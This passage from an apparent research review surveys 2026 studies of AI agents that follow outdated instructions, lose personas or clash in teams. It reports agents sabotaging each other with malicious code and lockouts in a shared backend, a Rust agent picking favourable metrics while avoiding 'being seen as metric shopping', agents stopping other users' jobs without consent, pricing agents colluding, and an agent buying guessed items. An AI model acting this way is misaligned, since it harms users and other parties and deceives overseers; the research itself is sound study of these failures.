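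This training reduced Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger reduction than in its attention to earlier replies in general. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with the clipped one. Llama-3.1-8B barely benefited, and its score with the full history fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. Diagonal attention therefore seems to be part of the problem in one small model, but may matter less in others. Wan and colleagues did not test current frontier models.

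The calendar agent that kept using "attendees" after the field was renamed "guests" may well have been copying its earlier calls. A direct test would be to replace those calls with a plain note of what they had achieved. If the agent had been copying, it should then follow the current tool definition and use "guests". If it still wrote "attendees", a mistaken belief or a habit from training would be a more likely explanation.

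### Failing to draw or act on the conclusion

An agent may see that something is wrong without working out what to do about it. In the AGNI tests, Grok-4.20 recognised problems about as often as GPT-5.5 but was much less likely to find the cause. If agents struggle to draw the right conclusion, telling them what has changed should help a great deal. In AGNI, doing so recovered most of the lost performance on average. A single sentence about a user's changed preference also helped in HorizonBench, though GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time.

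Other agents state the problem correctly but then ignore it. Liu and colleagues found many examples when they replaced the task with "xxxx" and told models that they could ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking for the task in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop.

Some of these actions were harmless, such as looking around before choosing a goal. In the shop, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions without a known task, and in 920 of them it acknowledged that the requirements were missing. A second model classified all 920 as depending on details the agent didn't have. In another example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal. Because it had already selected grey curtains, it guessed that grey was a requirement and bought them.

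The environment strongly affected whether agents went ahead. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its recent steps suggested an obvious next one, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it. It acted in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. An obvious next step seems to make an agent continue despite a problem that it would otherwise stop to ask about.

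Training an agent to restate the task did not solve this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one test, the trained model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording.

An agent's written statements don't reliably show what it has understood. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the missing task in fewer than 3% of its actions in each environment, but it typically returned only about 100 characters of written analysis. The low rate may therefore reflect how little of its reasoning was visible rather than what it noticed. The statements from DeepSeek and Qwen may not have influenced their actions at all.

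"It knew and did it anyway" also describes a pattern without explaining it. An obvious next step plausibly caused the curtain purchase. Claude Code's similar-looking behaviour with stale files may have a different cause. It reported the conflict in nearly every reply and still followed the file, possibly because it had concluded that the file was right and the code needed correcting. If so, its actions were consistent with its reasoning, and the question is why it trusted the file.

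### Matching the explanations to the findings

The table matches the main results on instruction files, changed needs and altered environments with the four explanations. Few of these experiments were designed to distinguish between the explanations, so most of the matches are judgements about which explanation fits best.

| Finding | Best explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents follow a stale file until one sentence gives the code priority | Ranking | Why Claude Code usually ignored the file on money and configuration |
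| Agents keep refactoring clean code when a user keeps asking | Obedience to a fresh request | Whether the user really wants more changes |
| Small models give an old value after many updates | Competition for attention, similar to imitation | The old values came from the prompt, not from the model's own replies |
| Assistants miss a preference that changed after a life event | Failure to draw the conclusion | Some models still choose badly after someone states the change |
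| Agents do worse in an environment that researchers altered beforehand | Habits from training, and failure to find the cause | How much each contributes |
| Agents go back to a group of tools that used to work | Imitation | Whether clearing the history would stop it |
| Agents describe a business rule the same way after it changes | Failure to draw the conclusion | Many of the descriptions were wrong before the change |

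The stale-file result is the clearest match because the other explanations predict it poorly. Each run started fresh, so the agent had no earlier work to imitate. The balanced design rules out a general habit of writing print or logging, and Claude Code noticed the conflict without help. The added sentence left the stale line and its position in the context unchanged. It told the agent which source should take priority and so, in the terms of OpenAI's policy, delegated authority to the code.

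Both harnesses put the user's own instruction file before the project's file in the same message, so the sentence came before the stale line. Under the rule in *IH-Challenge*, the later of two instructions of equal rank wins. If the agents had followed the latest instruction, they would still have obeyed the stale line. Instead, they seem to have treated the sentence as a rule for settling disagreements between the file and the code.

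The reversal alone doesn't prove the ranking explanation. In Ye's tool-switching test, a short policy in the system prompt made the stronger models adapt much better, even though no earlier instruction told them to keep using the old tools. A clear instruction can correct many kinds of behaviour, whatever caused them. The case for ranking depends on the rest of the stale-file experiment, especially the fact that Claude Code followed the file after it had identified the conflict.

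The instruction hierarchy does not explain why agents return to failing tools. In Ye's test, no instruction favoured any group of tools. The record of a tool's earlier success and the notice that it had failed were both tool output, so they had the same rank. The agent's own earlier calls had no authority, so an agent that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have had no reason to prefer the old group.

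Imitation is a better explanation for some of those runs, especially those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which kept returning to the tool group it had settled on. Researchers could test this by removing the earlier successful calls from the context just before a tool group fails. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro was copying its own calls, it should then find the new group sooner. MiMo-V2.5 should improve much less, because it had seldom settled on a group.

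## How do fixed instructions affect agents that work alongside each other?

An agent's instructions usually cover what its own user wants, but not what other people have asked their agents to do. When several agents share a codebase, a calendar or a budget, each agent's situation keeps changing for reasons its prompt doesn't cover. For instance, an agent may find that a file it edited an hour ago has been overwritten by another agent, and nothing in its context explains why. To respond well, it has to work out that somebody else has a legitimate request, and what its own user would want given that request.

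Agents with fixed instructions often fail to work well together. In one experiment, copies of the same model sabotaged each other after being given incompatible orders. It is unclear how much of the conflict came from following those orders and how much from mistaking each other for attackers. The evidence is better for a less dramatic problem, in which each agent carries out its own request but the results don't fit together.

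### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the sabotage experiment and several others on groups of Claude models. Each run of the sabotage experiment used three copies of one model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The researchers told all three to migrate the same Python backend, the server side of an application, but gave each a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model. They based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use.

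The three migrations could not all succeed. Every model quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work. The agents began to protect their own changes and sabotage each other's, sometimes with malicious code. The runs ended in four ways.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent took away the others' access to the shared machine |
| **Passivity** | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part |
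| **Truce** | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down |
| **Not settled** | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models also tended to settle sooner, mostly within two hours.

Mythos agents often locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating a truce, so the 98% measures how runs ended, not the damage the agents did earlier. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, since they can also use force more quickly. In many of the truces, agents apologised in commit messages or notes, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, which is often the right response to an order that turns out to be ambiguous.

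### A contest that no user agreed to

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose a language by comparing how well the application performed in each. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

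The losing agents adapted by dropping an instruction they could no longer carry out without conflict, and the backend ended up in a single language. But it isn't clear that their users would have wanted this. Someone who asked for Go might accept Rust after hearing about a colleague's request, or might have a reason for choosing Go that a speed test doesn't measure, such as a team that doesn't know Rust. The agents never found out which was true, and nobody responsible for the backend had decided that performance should determine the language.

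*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for a user, uses "capitulation" for a similar failure, in which an agent concedes its user's stated position under pressure. For example, a seller's agent immediately accepts a lower price for a used car when the buyer threatens to walk away. The term fits the Go and TypeScript agents only loosely, because they faced no ultimatum and had agreed to the contest beforehand. But the result for the user is much the same, because the agent gave away something it had no authority to give away.

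Agents can settle a conflict without dropping anyone's request. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that work for different people, includes a demonstration in which two agents planned to edit the same login code, one to fix a security hole and the other to reorganise the code. After the system notified both agents of the overlap, each independently concluded that the security fix should go first. A single demonstration doesn't show how often agents would agree. The user who wanted the reorganisation has to wait but still gets it, which makes such an agreement much easier to justify than the one about Rust.

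### Adherence or mistaken hostility?

The backend conflict can be read as over-adherence on a large scale. Each agent had an order, saw evidence that others were working towards something different, and carried on. Anthropic partly takes this view, writing that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating "in the name of their directive".

The order explains why an agent kept trying to migrate the backend, but not why it attacked its colleagues' work. "Move this to Rust" does not authorise sabotage, and most users who gave that order would be appalled by it. The agents' mistaken belief about the others may better explain the attacks. An agent that sees its changes disappear, and doesn't know that anyone else is entitled to work on the backend, may conclude that an intruder is responsible.

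Some of the evidence supports this explanation. All the models assumed the obstruction was deliberate, and in many of the runs that ended well, the agents had recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. But agents that reached a truce had also stopped insisting on their own order, so either change could explain the truces. One Mythos Preview agent is a counterexample, because it weighed locking the others out against an endless conflict even though it evidently didn't think they were intruders. Its reasoning described a lockout as "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Anthropic doesn't report whether this agent went ahead.

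A few changes to the experiment would help to separate the two causes.

| Change | What continued sabotage would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell each agent at the start that colleagues gave the others different target languages | Adherence to the order, since the agents would have no reason to suspect an attack |
| Keep the agents unaware of each other, but tell them to stop and report if anyone else is changing the backend | Mistaken hostility, since the order itself would tell them to stop |
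| Give all three agents the same target language, so that they get in each other's way only by accident | Mistaken hostility, since their orders would no longer conflict |

Anthropic reports none of these comparisons. For now, the most plausible explanation is that both causes contributed: the order set the goal, and the assumed attack made extreme measures seem justified.

The closest outside evidence is *ClashBench* (2026), which tests agents that need a resource something else is already using. With default instructions, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered with the existing user in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the runs in which they hadn't recognised the conflict. Part of this difference is almost true by definition, because it is hard to interfere deliberately with something you haven't noticed, but recognising that the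 resource was in use clearly wasn't enough to stop agents from interfering.

Agents in that test also often told the user about the conflict and then went ahead without waiting for approval, much as Claude Code reported an outdated instruction file and then followed it. Sometimes they described the disruption as routine or reversible. This suggests that agents can disrupt other agents simply to finish a task, since one would not describe a defence against an attacker that way.

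### When each agent has only its own request

Agents can also produce incompatible work when their instructions don't conflict. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. An agent given both requests can write one sorting command that handles both. If each request goes to a different agent, both agents may replace the same command, and their versions then clash when someone combines them.

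Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of requests to measure this. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the requests call for conflicting changes to the same code, although a single careful solution can satisfy both. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must match on a shared interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

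| | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% |
| **Two agents, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% |

Six other combinations of model and harness showed a similar gap. The agents didn't know about each other, so they couldn't have mistaken each other for attackers, and each usually passed the tests for its own request. So separate instructions are enough to produce incompatible work, even if sabotage requires something more.

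This would happen less often in practice than in the study, because Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that affect each other. They kept a contradictory pair only if the two reference solutions failed when merged, and a complementary pair only if the two reference solutions passed the shared test together but each failed it alone. Nothing in the agents' context revealed the other request, so they were not over-adhering to their instructions.

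Telling the agents only that another agent existed didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally wrote about the right things, such as the interface they had to share. But some read their messages late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports similar problems outside ordinary coding. In its 77 scenarios, each agent served one user and all the users drew on the same resource. In one group of scenarios, the users were researchers sharing an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't.

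Excessive loyalty to their own users doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher on the study's measure of value than runs of the same scenario without it. By that measure, agents that went ahead served the group better in this case than agents that held back, though the users whose jobs they stopped may have been worse off.

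The study's tests of personal assistants come closer to distinguishing agents that lacked information from agents that had it but didn't act on it. Groups of users shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone sent this request to the agent responsible for placing the order or booking. But the message entered that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67% of these runs. The final order or booking matched the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had the message, and 19 to 36% of the time when it didn't. Unread messages were therefore a large part of the problem, but agents that had the message still got the request wrong 32 to 44% of the time.

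Paliskara and colleagues also put rules in AGENTS.md that told agents not to override each other or check out early. The Claude teams improved but still did much worse than a single agent, and agents kept overriding each other. The rules helped less here than written rules did with coding conventions, perhaps because no rule can help with a message the agent hasn't received. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with the check, agents respected the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check.

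Precise instructions helped in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent patients a same-day appointment in a full calendar. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead, even in many cases where one agent had all the facts showing that the patient couldn't wait. The researchers then told every agent to accept no alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% because these fixed instructions settled in advance a choice that the agents kept getting wrong.

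### Roles, hierarchies and identical prompts

Developers often assign roles to agents in a team to prevent such problems. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) argues that agents need some structure to stay consistent, but that too much makes a team less adaptable. If so, a team with strict roles should perform noticeably better or worse than one without.

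Anthropic found little difference in results between three prompts for organizing agents' work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents, sharing a forum and a repository, had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In one prompt, Anthropic told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, it told them which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the third, it appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. All three prompts resulted in bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast for human players.

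However, the products were all poor, so their quality is of little help in judging the prompts. Anthropic's other measures, such as the share of proposed code changes that the team merged, are averages over the three prompts, so they don't show whether hierarchy helped the agents coordinate. They do differ widely between models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but finished few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged their work.

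Hierarchy did help in the shared-budget scenarios. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, and every version of this arrangement beat the leaderless teams. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight also outperformed the single agent. A leader may help more when the team has to make one clear choice, such as which jobs to drop, than when it has to design an entertaining game.

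Another experiment by Anthropic compared fixed assignments with free choice by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one arrangement, each agent worked alone on the part of the code the researchers assigned it. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. With Mythos Preview, the agents working alone found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the group found 266 using 27 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code assigned to the lone agents. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The group's advantage therefore came largely from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find.

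Giving every agent the same prompt causes a different problem. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

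The agents had no instruction to choose that name or send so many requests. They behaved alike because they had the same model, the same prompt and much the same context, and Anthropic didn't vary these separately. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents will come from different companies and have different histories. But an operator that gives a thousand agents the same instruction file removes some of that variety, and an outdated line in the file would then mislead all of them at once.

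Agents that follow their instructions perfectly can also cooperate at everyone else's expense. In a pricing game, each agent was told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

### Personality prompts

A system prompt can also fix how an agent treats the other agents on its team. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave every agent in a team a system prompt that described it as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. The teams wrote code, developed research ideas or bargained over prices. The researchers scored coding and research by how many milestones a team completed, as judged by a language model.

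The prompt changed how all the models talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, the share of contributions that raised a question, objection or suggestion instead of accepting a teammate's point rose from 44% to 93%. The prompt's effect on results depended on the task and the model.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | Disagreeable prompt | Neutrally worded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding milestones, GPT-4o** | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
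| **Coding milestones, Claude Sonnet 4** | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| **Research milestones, GPT-4o** | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| **Research milestones, Claude Sonnet 4** | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| **Bargains agreed, GPT-4o** | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| **Bargains agreed, Claude Sonnet 4** | 31% | 0% | 10% |

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that rudeness between agents does not harm their code because a program has to meet formal requirements however the agents writing it treat each other. A research proposal has no such requirements. This explanation is plausible, but the coding tests used only five tasks. Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, and the drops for GPT-4o and DeepSeek were moderate, though not significant. The safer conclusion is that disagreeable prompts did less harm in coding, rather than none.

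The last column comes from a neutral prompt that described the agents as direct, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o's research teams mostly recovered with this prompt, so much of the damage to them came from the hostile wording. Grok-3 and DeepSeek teams still did badly at research.

Bargaining provides the best evidence on how literally agents took the prompt. GPT-4o agents with the disagreeable prompt moved away from their opening price in 90% of runs, almost as often as ordinary agents, but accepted an offer in only 1%. As a control, the researchers told other agents never to accept an offer, and these moved away from their opening price in only 63% of runs. The disagreeable agents kept bargaining, but their fixed manner prevented them from reaching a deal.

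This shows that a trait written once into a system prompt can apply in settings where it defeats the purpose of the work. It isn't over-adherence as defined here, because nothing changed during the task and the researchers wanted the agents to be disagreeable. A small pilot also suggests that a trait's effect depends on the agent's place in the team. GPT-4o research teams completed 9.7 milestones, close to normal, with one disagreeable agent in the lead position, but 4.2 with the same agent in the second position. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

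### Roles that suit only one kind of task

Some systems choose a team's roles and connections automatically by testing different arrangements on sample tasks and keeping the one that works best. Researchers call these systems adaptive, but they adapt only before the team starts work. After that, the roles are as fixed as if a person had written them.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether such teams can handle new kinds of task. The researchers tuned each team on one of six subjects, including law, science and mathematics, and then tested it on all six. A team tuned on law scored 63.5% on law and averaged 55.8% on the other five subjects. But the tests differ in difficulty, so comparing teams on the same test is fairer. On the law questions, teams tuned on four of the other subjects scored between 53.4% and 63.2%, not far below the law team,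 while the team tuned on common-sense questions scored 0.6%.

All those common-sense questions had true-or-false answers, and the team's roles suited only that format. When the law test offered several options, the team often couldn't produce a valid answer. In one example of this failure, the agent responsible for the final answer replied "True" to a multiple-choice question. This resembles over-adherence, since the agent was given the question and still answered in the old format.

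The researchers also swapped the roles and the connections separately. Using another subject's roles lowered accuracy by an average of 13.0 points, while using another subject's connections lowered it by 1.24. Much of the 13-point drop probably comes from the true-or-false roles, but it makes sense that roles matter more, because agents read only the roles as instructions.

So and colleagues also measured whether agents kept to their roles. Their score for each agent is:

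role alignment = similarity of its output to its role × (1 − average similarity of its output to the other agents' outputs)

An agent's role alignment is high if its work matches its job description and differs from its teammates' work. When a team tuned on law answered science questions, its role alignment fell to 22% of its usual level. Yet it got 41.8% of the questions right, slightly more than the 38.9% that the team tuned on science got right. In this situation, which So and colleagues call illusory coordination, the answers are good although the intended teamwork has broken down.

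An agent that drops an unsuitable role to work on the question can be seen as adapting, though researchers have treated this as a failure. In one of their examples, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to solve a physics problem instead. Extracting legal text from the problem would have been useless, so the agent was right to change tasks, even if the designers can no longer explain why the team succeeds.

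### What counts of team failures leave out

So and colleagues sorted their failures with MAST, a list of 14 ways in which agent teams fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the list in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading records of more than 200 runs from seven systems, which mostly used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The most common failure they found was repeating a step that the team had already completed (17.14% of all failures), followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions (13.98%) and failing to ask for clarification (11.65%). Disobeying a role made up only 0.50%, and ignoring another agent's input 0.17%.

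These numbers are weak evidence about over-adherence because MAST has no category for following an outdated instruction. Such a case might be labeled as a repeated step or a failure to ask, and it couldn't appear at all in runs where the team's task never changed. The later *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers 3,211 failed runs, has a closer category, "dogmatic disagreement or refusal to revise", which is among its rarest labels. This is some evidence that agents seldom argue stubbornly for their first position, but an agent can also agree to change and then carry on as before.

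### Changing the task or the team midway

*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting that kind of agent. In its example, two agents are repairing a water network when their orders change to delivering bottled water. One agent receives the new order, replies "Understood" and keeps repairing. The other has lost its connection and also keeps repairing. Both are doing obsolete work, but only the first is over-adhering, because the second has no evidence of the change. The simulation records separately when an agent receives a notice, acknowledges it, changes its plan and acts on the new plan. Using scripted agents, the researchers showed that quite different failures can produce identical figures for completed tasks and acknowledged messages.

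Their results with a language model are much less informative, because the small model they used, Qwen3-4B, was too weak to show whether a competent team would persist with old orders. It failed all three runs even when nothing changed. After a change of orders, it completed 9 of 18 required tasks, compared with 15 of 18 in the unchanged version. None of the agents adopted the new objective, but only a third of them had received the notice. In a separate check, the model had to acknowledge a notice, adopt it and pass it on, but it just acknowledged the same notice three times.

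A teammate can also change course without announcing it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this in a cooking game where an agent has to do whatever its partner isn't doing. A standard agent correctly identified what its partner was doing 78% of the time in the most open kitchen. But in 41% of the decisions where it was right about its partner, it still chose or continued an unhelpful task, such as the one its partner was doing.

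The researchers then added a rule for interrupting the agent. A small program estimates how likely the partner's latest actions would be if the partner were still doing the job the agent assumes. If that probability falls below a threshold, and the earlier estimate was stable and confident, the agent stops and makes a new plan. Its estimates of the partner were no more accurate than before (79%), but the share of unhelpful decisions fell to 20%, so a good part of the problem was when the agent reconsidered its plan. In a kitchen where the two had to depend on each other, the share fell only from 47% to 42%. The agent in this test was following its own plan, not a written instruction, but the same delay could affect an agent whose instructions assume that a colleague is doing a particular job.

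New information from colleagues is not always a good reason for an agent to change its mind. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and groups of other models in 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another test, one of an agent's four sources regularly lied. The weaker models were too trusting, and the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% when the source lied most often. Making agents more willing to change their minds would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

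Membership changes raise the same difficulty. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on staffing levels, with each member holding one private fact. Six current models each attempted eight versions of the task under every condition. A group succeeded if its decision was close to the right answer and its members' answers were close to each other.

| What happened during the discussion | Successes when announced | Successes when silent |
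|---|---|---|
| **A member joined late** | 36 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| **A member restarted** | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| **A member left after explaining its estimates** | 32 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| **A member left after giving only numbers** | 14 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Groups succeeded in 43 of 48 runs with no change, so most changes did only modest harm as long as members had explained themselves. Surprisingly, groups did worse when someone told them a member had left than when the member left unannounced. The departed member's fact was still true and the group still needed it. Perhaps the announcement led the others to discount what that member had said. If so, these groups adapted too much and would have done better to keep relying on what they already knew. Gao doesn't test this explanation, and there was only one run for each combination of model, version and condition.

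A new agent can also inherit its predecessor's drift from the goal through the history that remains. Replacing an agent can cause problems even when the new one is stronger. *TeamTR* (2026) describes three models being trained as a team. When the researchers replaced the smallest with a much more capable model, the team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Most of the drop disappeared when they first trained the new model to fit the team's way of working.

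## Why do the same models also forget or override their instructions?

Agents often follow an outdated line in an instruction file, but in other experiments models stop following instructions that are still valid. Some lose their assigned persona during a long conversation, and some change the terms of a document a user asked them to write without telling the user.

The same model can follow one instruction too rigidly and ignore another, because its behaviour depends on what else is in its context and on what its training favours. In the shared-backend experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 kept escalating in the name of its order. In a test described below, when the conversation already contained replies that broke a simple instruction about how to reply, the model followed that instruction in only 49% of trials.

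### Personas that fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. A system message gave each model the persona of a fictional character, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations and made ordinary requests in the other half, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

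The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut, so any change in the answers came from the conversation history. A second model scored how well each reply in the conversations fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character.

All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user made ordinary requests. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. The system message still fit within the models' limits, since the longest conversations took up 60,000 to 110,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and every model could hold at least 131,000.

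The models were therefore returning to their default behaviour while the instruction was still in their context. Ordinary requests may speed this up, because a plain shortbread recipe satisfies a request for one just as well as a recipe written in the persona of a vampire. The return to default also had a benefit, since models with a persona at first complied with harmful requests more often than models without one, and this difference shrank as the persona faded.

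Few people would notice the full effect in a chatbot, since these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. But an agent can easily take 100 steps in one job.

### How a prompt loses influence

These models are transformers, which divide a fixed total of attention among all the tokens so far. As the text grows, the same total is divided among more tokens, while the prompt stays the same length. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of *P* tokens would receive *P*/(*P* + *t*) of it after *t* more tokens. A 500-token prompt would receive half the attention after another 500 tokens and 1% after another 49,500.

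Real models don't spread attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's effect on them fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states as it processed that text. Any difference between the states had to come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup>. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time the text grows tenfold. Untrained networks of the same design had an α of only 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes models forget a prompt faster. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, a prompt's direct influence must eventually vanish, but the proof gives no useful limit on that influence at the lengths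 in the experiment.

The results apply most directly to text unrelated to the prompt. A model's own replies can carry an instruction forward. If a model is told to answer in French, for instance, each French reply makes the next more likely to be in French, even if the model barely attends to the instruction any more. By the same logic, one reply in English could weaken the instruction's effect.

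Xiang also tried increasing the model's attention to the prompt. In a test with a French-only instruction, this raised compliance but also made the model talk about the instruction. In conversations with several turns, a boost that grew as the text got longer worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size. The models were small and the texts were at most about 2,000 tokens long, so the rate of forgetting could be quite different in current agents.

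### When earlier replies break the instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested what happens when a model's own replies seem to contradict an instruction. In one version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 questions, each answered "EU" as if by the model, and the user never objects. The model then answers a new question itself.

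Some instructions required a fixed reply like this one. Others required a way of replying, such as translating into Russian when the inserted replies were in French, so the wording varied from one reply to the next. The table shows 6 of the 13 models. The switch point is the smallest number of inserted replies at which the model obeyed the instruction in at most half of the trials.

| Model | Fixed replies: obeyed | Fixed replies: switch point | Varied replies: obeyed | Varied replies: switch point |
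|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| **GPT-5.2, no reasoning** | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| **Hermes-4 70B** | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

GPT-5.2 stopped giving a fixed reply after a single contrary example, but when the instruction called for varied replies, it kept following it until there were 43. Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models to find out why. In one, the models had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", which takes some thought but produces one-word answers. They dropped this instruction about as easily as the one to give a fixed reply. In the other, they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences of facts on a set topic. They kept to this instruction at least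 as well as to those in the translation and coding tests. Models seem to follow an instruction for longer when the replies vary, probably because an identical word is easier to copy.

An agent's tool calls often look alike, so an agent that repeats the same call may be closer to the conditions of the fixed-reply test than one that writes prose, but this study did not test tool calls.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate of obedience from 57% to 92% with varied replies, and Hermes-4's from 2% to 68% with fixed replies. However, Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

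These failures add to the earlier evidence that agents imitate their own replies, and here the imitation overrode an explicit instruction. But copying could also be a reasonable inference, since a user who sees twenty wrong answers and keeps asking questions may no longer care about the instruction. One unchallenged reply is much weaker evidence of that, so GPT-5.2's immediate switch looks more like imitation. A version of the test in which the user complained about the inserted replies would help separate the two explanations.

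Later text can also affect how a model follows an instruction without openly contradicting it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a prompt redefined a word and then included one sentence that used it. Models applied the new definition differently depending on how that sentence related to it.

### Goals inherited from another agent

A history can pull an agent away from its goal even when a different model wrote it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions. No stock served both goals. The researchers measured goal drift as:

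drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

A score of 0 means the agent followed the goal completely. An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

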